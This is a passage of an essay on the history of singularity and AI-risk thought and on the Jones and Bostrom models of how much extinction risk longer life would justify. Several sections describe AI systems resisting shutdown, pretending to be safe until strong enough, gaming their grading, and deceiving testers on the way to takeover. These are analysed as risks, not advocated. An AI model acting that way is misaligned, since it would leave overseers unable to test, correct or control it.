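Yudkowsky was 17 when he told the Extropians' list about his new essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced that it included an "Interim Meaning of Life," which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later version of the essay, he wrote that he had had enough of disease, old age, world hunger and "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day." At that rate, about 55 million die during each year of delay. This version may not show what he thought in 1996. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than 2000, and that copy mentions an institute that did not exist when he first wrote the essay.

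In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the same list that he was still sure superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms." He still advocated the singularity. "So we'll die? All the other generations have died," he wrote, and he suggested that humanity's death might be worthwhile if it produced something greater. He added that his dedication would hardly change if the relevant probabilities varied between 0 and 90 percent.

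Two years later, Yudkowsky (2000) made a less strange argument for speed. *The Plan to Singularity* defined failure as any event that sterilized the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause, and that people needed a superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. His plan was to build a "seed AI," a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, to beat nanotechnology, but did not claim that these were the most likely dates.

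Yudkowsky's plan also covered politics. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley, suppliers of supercomputers who would "turn a blind eye" at the right moment, and "no interference from politicians." He thought supporters should oppose any regulation of AI and evade it if it passed. If American law became too inconvenient, he thought the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

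Yudkowsky was already trying to prevent extinction when he wanted to hasten the singularity. At the time he saw AI as the remedy, but he later came to see it as the cause. The race was a mistake even by his own reasoning, because the nanotechnology he feared had not been built by 2010 and still hasn't been.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, as the institute is now called, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then began working on how to make an AI friendly and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. The institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003.

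The assumption explains how Yudkowsky could be so calm in 1998. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting carries a 30 percent risk of extinction from nanotechnology, and that a hurried AI project carries a 60 percent risk of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone. If any superintelligence is bound to do what is right, then even that outcome is for the best, and there is no reason to wait. Without the assumption, hurrying doubles the risk of extinction. The estimates of danger are the same with or without the assumption, so someone could know about the danger for years without changing plans, as Yudkowsky apparently did.

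His change of mind took some time. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already treated an AI's benevolence as something its designers had to produce, and warned that AI psychology would differ from human psychology. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates a more serious shock to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realized what they would have done. The essay is part of a series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, in which he uses himself as an example of how irrational belief works.

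In *Raised in Technophilia*, from the same series, Yudkowsky describes a childhood in which the people who feared technology were plainly the villains. His father used to say that under the present system, the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. A boy raised this way would probably find it easier to believe that a new technology would turn out well than that the government should stop it.

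### From "create" to "prevent"

American charities state their main purpose on their tax forms. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the institute's statements of purpose, and the institute's website has the latest one.

| First used | Stated purpose, in part |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
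| 2010 | "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2013 | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |
| Current website | "help prevent human extinction from the development of artificial superintelligence" |

The word "Friendly" in the first row seems to contradict MIRI's account of its founding. But charities file these forms after the year they cover, so the wording could date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing about friendly AI. Or he may have wanted a friendly AI from the start and thought friendliness would be easy.

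For at least ten years after Yudkowsky changed his mind, the institute still thought it might have to build a superintelligence itself. Its 2010 statement adds the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology, but is still mainly about how to make a self-improving AI. The 2013 statement still includes a duty to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary. The institute reasoned that someone was going to build a superintelligence, so people who understood the danger should do it first. This resembles the plan of 2000, with careless AI developers in place of nanotechnology as the threat.

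From 2006 to 2012, the institute also ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. The talks covered AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, and included both the old hopes and the new fears. The investor Peter Thiel, the institute's most prominent backer, had begun matching donations to it in the winter of 2005. At the 2010 summit he met Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were looking for money for a new company, DeepMind, and he became one of its first investors. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." Yudkowsky's warnings had led some listeners to try to build AGI by persuading them that it was possible and enormously powerful.

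### Singularity University

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University on a NASA research campus in California in 2009. It was never an accredited university. Its summer students had to design projects that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years, and executives paid to hear which technologies were about to transform their industries. The course covered the dangers, but its main message was that exponentially growing technologies would help solve poverty, disease and other large problems. The school considered leaders unprepared for these technologies, and its remedy was to teach them and start companies.

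For several years, two organizations in the same part of California used the word "singularity" for nearly opposite purposes. In December 2012, Singularity University bought the summit. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, welcomed the sale because the summit had always been "more SU-like than SI-like." The institute agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

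The new name also suited an organization that wanted to seem more serious. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky had publicly explained why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend donations to the institute. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, was already trying to make it more professional. After the sale he cut back public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research into friendly AI. Concern for the institute's reputation probably explains part of this change, but it does not explain the institute's worry about AI, which began about ten years earlier.

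### Bostrom and existential risk

Bostrom took a more academic approach. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of all political views. They wanted to free transhumanism from the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier groups. From 2005 to 2024, Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied human enhancement and threats to human survival.

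In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted such outcomes into four kinds. In a *bang*, a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In a *crunch*, people survive but can never become posthuman. In a *shriek*, posthumans appear, but their future is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things that made it valuable.

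Three of these four kinds refer to posthumans, so Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who became a critic of the movement, has a point. Torres told Mindplex that existential risk was "tightly bound up with transhumanism from the start." But Torres goes too far in saying that it was originally defined as anything that might prevent a posthuman civilization, because extinction would count even for someone who wanted people to stay as they are.

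One of Bostrom's bangs was a badly programmed superintelligence. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky's "spare atoms" described a similar outcome, but with the assurance that the machine was doing the right thing. Bostrom also recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Unlike the Extropians, he thought the need to prevent extinction could override a nation's sovereignty.

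*Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. Bostrom argued that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paper clips. This directly contradicts what Yudkowsky believed in the 1990s. Bostrom also argued that most goals would give a machine similar reasons to avoid being switched off, protect its goals and acquire resources. A machine could therefore be dangerous without hating anyone, and it might pretend to be safe until it was strong enough to pursue its goals openly.

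Bostrom wanted more time to solve the control problem and more cooperation among the builders of such a machine, but he did not conclude that nobody should build it. A year later, he said "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed." In a 2003 paper, discussed in the next section, he explained why he thought both haste and safety mattered.

### Two explanations of the change

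Taillandier has studied the history of these ideas in two works. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) draws mainly on American sources from the 1960s onward and describes three ways of imagining the posthuman future, each with its own idea of who or what shapes history.

In the *Promethean* future, individuals remake themselves and have unlimited freedom to do so. Cryonics is the clearest case, since each customer decides individually to try to escape death. In the *spontaneous* future, progress comes from the market, which combines knowledge that no planner could collect. Taillandier connects this future with nanotechnology. In the *scalar* future, what matters is the sum of everyone's interests over a very long time, and this future depends on artificial superintelligence.

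These differences help explain why the goal shifted from hastening the singularity to preventing extinction. Cryonics can fail a customer without harming anyone else, and a market can recover from a failed company. But when someone adds up the interests of everyone who may ever live, one irreversible mistake outweighs nearly everything else. Bostrom's early work takes this third approach, while More's principles combine the first two.

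In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of the posthuman future. The libertarian version promises revolutionary change, while the liberal version promises gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement. The conservative version aims to preserve intelligence and civilization over the long term by reducing existential risk. The word "conservative" fits because the main task is to prevent a loss, even though supporters of this version hope to fill the galaxy with posthumans. The versions overlapped in time. Yudkowsky feared extinction in 2000, and Singularity University was still promoting expansion long after 2002.

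Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism* that transhumanists recast an unpopular program as a humanitarian one, first by promising to save lives and then by promising to prevent catastrophes. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good, later brought the program to a larger public. Gleiberman describes the emphasis on danger as a form of inoculation, in which promoters of a technology protect themselves from criticism by admitting its faults in advance while they go on promoting it.

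Gleiberman has good evidence that some of this was deliberate. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes, a leader of the World Transhumanist Association, advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make the new technologies safe and available to everyone. He argued this would win them more support. That same year, the Singularity Institute also promoted itself as a charity. It presented smarter-than-human AI as a way to solve "cancer, AIDS, world hunger, poverty," and asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else.

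But Hughes's advice was about how to win allies for human enhancement, and it does not show that Yudkowsky or Bostrom was insincere about AI. The fundraising appeal still promises that superintelligence will cure everything, which is almost the opposite of a turn to safety. Some committed transhumanists also thought the new emphasis was foreign to their movement. In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the transhumanist think tank IEET, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit."

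### Did the framing change the agenda?

If safety was mainly a way of presenting an old program, we would expect people to have changed their public statements before their private ones, or without changing their work, and to have avoided conclusions that would hurt the program. If arguments about uncontrolled AI came first, we would expect the change to appear in messages to friends before anyone tried to win over the public. We would also expect the people who changed their minds to have abandoned projects, admitted mistakes, and parted from allies who shared their hopes but rejected the arguments.

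The early record fits the second explanation better. In 1998, on a mailing list of fellow enthusiasts, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that superintelligence would kill everyone. Raising it there could not have helped to make transhumanism respectable. In 2003, about when MIRI says it turned to alignment, the institute dropped its plan to build a new programming language for AI, though the project may have had other problems.

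Not everyone in the movement changed their mind as Yudkowsky did. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist, was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010 and led a project to build AGI with its support. In his 2010 post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he accepted that AGI might be an existential risk, but said he had found no clear logical argument for the institute's much stronger claim that AGI would probably end in disaster unless its builders could prove it safe. He continued to work on AGI. He and Yudkowsky had the same hopes, belonged to the same movement and worked for the same organization, but they disagreed about the argument that unproven AGI would probably be disastrous.

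The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, after long careers outside transhumanism. Transhumanist writers had made the arguments for this risk widely known, but Hinton and Bengio found them convincing without relying on a transhumanist framing.

Framing helps explain which remedies people considered. After deciding that AI was the danger, Yudkowsky and his colleagues spent about twenty years looking mainly for a technical solution that a small group of very able people could find. MIRI dates its turn to government to 2023. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says it changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because policymakers and the public had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. The institute's origins in a libertarian movement may have made it slow to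 ask what governments could do, but before 2023 it also had good reason to expect that they would not listen.

In a paper published in April 2023, Gleiberman says that people in this movement regard a ban on superintelligence as wrongheaded. That was a fair description of Bostrom and many others, but a month earlier Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. This call doesn't fit Gleiberman's account well, since it is hard to see how trying to shut down an industry would promote it. Gleiberman is right, however, that the distant goal has survived. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and its leaders still hoped that enhanced or uploaded people might one day solve alignment.

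Most of this evidence is published writing, and several of the accounts are recollections. Yudkowsky described his change of mind about six years later, and MIRI described its founding more than twenty years later. Both benefit from a story about people honest enough to admit a huge mistake. Private letters, board minutes and budgets from 2000 to 2003 would be better evidence. Gleiberman's explanation would look much stronger if they showed the founders discussing how fear would appeal to donors before discussing whether the fear was justified. The messages of 1998 and 2000 are valuable because Yudkowsky wrote them before he had a change of mind to defend, and they support his later account on the main point.

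### The same ideas in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but he added that so far it was much less strange than people might expect. He described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He thought people would adapt, as they had with earlier technologies, because each step would seem manageable when it came.

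Altman's essay combines Vinge's metaphor, Good's feedback loop and Kurzweil's smooth curves. It drops the unpredictability that the metaphor stood for, since Altman describes the next ten years in some detail. He says developers should first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he gives the danger only a few sentences. Two years earlier, he had signed a public statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

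If the change is gentle, people can correct mistakes as they go and have little need for a way to halt development in an emergency. That is possible only if AI's contribution to its own improvement stays small enough for people to keep up. Progress can seem smooth to someone living through it and still reach a point where the builders have lost control, particularly if the machines behave well until then.

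Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* three months later. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. Governments would monitor powerful chips, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone outside the monitoring system. They also argue that if a country refused to stop, others should be willing to destroy its data centers. MIRI now calls stopping AI development "the only reasonable response" until someone solves alignment.

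Yudkowsky has therefore reversed the political part of his 2000 plan, which called for supporters to evade regulation and move abroad if necessary. But he still expects intelligence to give a machine overwhelming power, and still thinks a single event will decide humanity's future.

The treaty also has to overcome Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody gains by building a superintelligence first, because the winner dies with everyone else. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat, and they could accept inspections they would refuse in an ordinary arms race. But a government that thought the risk was 10 percent might still take the chance, especially if it feared a rival more. The proposal therefore depends on persuading the most important governments that the danger is close to certain, which even many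 people who fear extinction dispute.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is one of them. He attended MIRI's early research workshops but argued for years that AI would probably transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

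This warning includes Vinge's short deadline and Good's fear of losing control, but not the promise of immortality, the posthuman future or the race to build a friendly machine first. It also doesn't depend on a sudden leap in intelligence, because systems that had learned to deceive their graders could take over after a gradual change, once people relied on them for enough important work. Researchers can look for that kind of deception in present models, whereas in 1998 Yudkowsky could only speculate about what a superintelligence would want.

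## How much AI risk a longer life would justify

Anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone but might also cure aging has to decide how much risk the cure would justify. Several writers have used explicit models to estimate the acceptable risk of extinction, and their answers range from almost zero to 97 percent, mostly because they differ on whose lives to count and how to value them, not because they have different forecasts about AI.

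A person-affecting view judges choices by their effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. An impersonal view judges them by the total value of the outcomes, including lives that exist only because of the choice. If superintelligence could save the roughly 62 million people who die each year, delaying it by a year is a disaster on a person-affecting view but may hardly matter on an impersonal one.

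### When future lives count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year without it means the loss of many good lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed. If a civilization spread across the galaxies would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years.

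He thought utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of this conclusion. Safety still matters to them, because extinction would end existing people's chance of a very long life. But speed matters too, because most people now alive will be dead within sixty or seventy years.

### What a planner would risk for wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

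Judging by how people trade money against small risks, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of average consumption at about $40,000 a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 0.06 years of consumption and a gain of 0.10, so the planner runs it. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner stops once it is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12 from the beginning and the planner never starts.

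How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number γ in the standard formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where u is the value of a year of life at consumption c, death counts as zero, and ū is a constant. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the last term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent.

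With γ = 2, the formula becomes u = ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1, the figures for the value of life give ū = 7, so a year of life is worth 7 − 1 = 6. Infinite consumption would raise that to 7, an increase of only a sixth, which is a poor reason to risk losing every future year.

### Why longer lives are different

In a second model, Jones lets AI reduce mortality. The planner chooses once between using the AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction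 worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than infinite consumption. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so a year of life saved from disease counts the same as a year lost to AI. Greater wealth, however, can raise utility only up to a limit.

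The figure of about 25 percent comes from the effect of lower mortality on the value of future benefits. With 1 percent discounting and 1 percent mortality, a benefit of one unit a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units in total. If mortality falls to 0.5 percent, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 units. The planner could therefore accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent, even if the AI did not raise consumption.

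When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent (with γ = 2), as Bostrom would expect. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, which seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. The results differ because Jones's planner can't wait, so turning down the AI means higher mortality for every future generation and a permanently smaller population. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that humanity would get the benefits later if it survived. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, so his cutoffs apply only once waiting no longer helps.

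### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately takes the person-affecting view. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette, a gamble that a healthy person has no reason to take, while Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

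His simplest model assumes that the average person now has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. In general, launching is better when

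x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch (here 1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterward is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

The threshold depends on how much life people gain. If they had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If lifespans doubled to 150, as Amodei expects, the average person would have about 117 years left and the threshold would be about 66 percent.

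The acceptable risk also depends on age. A gain of 20 years would justify a 69 percent risk for an 80-year-old with nine years left, but only a 25 percent risk for a 20-year-old with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore tend to mean launching sooner.

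### How long to wait

Few people think the only options are now and never. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start.

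If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of one in forty. But about one person in forty dies during that year. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent instead, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, which far outweighs the loss from deaths.

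| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In the model, a long delay makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, so a long delay is unnecessary. When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk little and people die in the meantime, so launching is better even at risks that almost anyone would find appalling.

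Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a 3 percent discount rate, which makes distant years count for less. At that rate, the 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as the 40, and the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The second assumes that life after AGI is twice as good, which raises the threshold. The third makes the choice somewhat more cautious by allowing for the fact that most people value ten extra years more if they would otherwise have 30 years than if they would have 1,390. The table adds the refinements one at a time.

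| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | no delay |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after AGI | no delay | 6.7 years | no delay |
| And extra years worth less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The middle column is fairly stable, but in the right-hand column the best delay ranges from nothing to 29 years. Someone who expects slow progress on safety gets little guidance from these models until they decide how much they care about the distant future and how good they expect it to be.

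### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent during the following year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

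If AGI is available at once and the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause in this scenario is about 1.3 years, just long enough to make the rapid gains in safety. During a longer pause, too many people would die for each further improvement. If AGI is five years away by default but developers can speed it up, the best course at a starting risk of 20 percent is to eliminate the entire five-year wait and then pause for about 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

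At these rates, a pause of 1.3 years would lower the risk from 50 percent to about 26 percent, so the launch would still not be safe. The advice to hurry also assumes that safety research will speed up once AGI exists. This is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a plan. But an AGI might behave well in tests until it was free to act, and researchers might then become more confident without making it much safer.

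Bostrom also models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. It is then better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing than to fix a launch date in advance. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, a difference of 800 million expected deaths.

### Would rejuvenation follow?

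All these results assume that a successful superintelligence would soon restore people to youthful health. So far the evidence that anyone can halt aging comes mostly from animals and early human studies. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years of life, and otherwise leaves them with their usual 40. The average is still 176 years, and the threshold falls only from 97 to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

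A small chance of an enormous lifespan can therefore still justify a large AI risk, but only for someone who values the year 3000 as much as next year. With a 10 percent chance of rejuvenation and a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold for acceptable risk is about 7 percent, close to what Jones found for wealth alone.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. On LessWrong, one reader objected that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but has been slow so far. The reply is fair,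 but this slow progress is also a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring quick medical results, since some of the obstacles, such as long clinical trials, have little to do with a shortage of intelligence.

The models also treat failure as death, never as anything worse. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. Nobody knows whether the correction for survivable misalignment is larger than the one for outcomes worse than death.

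### Do only existing people count?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected most strongly to leaving out future generations. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another critic that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and so worth studying separately. He replied to Habryka that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

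Bostrom is probably right about governments, but caring less about future people is different from not caring about them at all. In his model, the end of humanity is bad only because it kills the people alive at the time. If everyone became infertile and lived out a happy life, his model would count nothing as lost, and very few voters or politicians would agree with that.

The same formula gives a very different answer on an impersonal view, because almost the only drawback of delay is then the danger that something else destroys humanity first. If that danger is 0.1 percent a year, it replaces the 2.5 percent yearly death rate. With a 20 percent AI risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 29 years, and the remaining risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent. If the danger from other causes is 1 percent a year, the best delay is about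 eight years. On an impersonal view, a long delay is therefore best only if the world is fairly safe without superintelligence. Even then, some risk may be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept more risk.

A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the model for a compromise between the two extremes, in which people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months, and the risk would then be about 6 percent instead of 19. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years. The sacrifice is larger than "10 percent" suggests, however, because about a quarter of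 the people now alive would die before the launch.

### What people want besides years

Even people who think only about those now alive care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom considers love for relatives, which might lead grandparents to accept a delay for their grandchildren and young people to want to hurry for their parents. He expects these effects roughly to cancel out. He told Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world, and that a wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

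That answer is too narrow because it ignores whether existing people want humanity to continue. If they do, extinction would frustrate that wish as well as shorten their lives, so a person-affecting analysis should count both.

People may also dislike large gambles more than the models allow. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He adjusts for this using studies of how people value length of life, but the participants had no experience of living for centuries.

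Some people think there is little value in living past about 70. If they are right, superintelligence offers much less, and it would be best to delay it significantly longer. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view may be thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it, and over two-thirds would part with a month or less. This is good evidence that people still value life at 80, but weaker evidence that they would at 800.

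### Consent

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, was shocked by the paper partly because it never discusses consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

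Kulveit had raised a similar problem with the surgery comparison, and Bostrom replied that someone can analyze a patient's options without claiming the right to decide. He also expects that the people and institutions that decide will not be the most legitimate ones, so he finds it more useful to ask what others should push for. Separating the analysis from the decision is reasonable, but the comparison makes the gamble seem acceptable partly because readers imagine a patient who has chosen it. It is much harder to defend operating on eight billion people when most of them have not been asked.

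A long pause would also affect people who never agreed to it, including those who would die waiting. Supporters of speed sometimes compare a government enforcing a pause to someone stopping a surgeon from saving a patient. The comparison would work if the surgery put only that patient at risk, but developing AI could kill everyone else too. Consent doesn't settle how long a pause should last, but it is a strong reason not to let a few companies decide.

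### A threshold is not a policy

A critic described a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, with a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, as acceptable by the standards of the simplest model. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk "acceptable." The model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions. It gives the same result if 97 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own model and notes that many people would be more cautious about the risk of extinction.

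Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the paper's stated restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause," because it would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. That is somewhat unfair, since Bostrom states the paper's limits several times. But in the conclusion he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

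The paper also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. These are serious risks, but the paper has no matching list of ways that a rush to AGI could go wrong, such as by provoking rivals to cut back on safety.

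Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, and the best pause in his scenario lasts more than a year. Any developer can start being "swift to harbor" today, but being "slow to berth" with a longer pause would require rivals to reach an agreement before the race to AGI was over.

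## Whether the singularity is a religious or ideological belief

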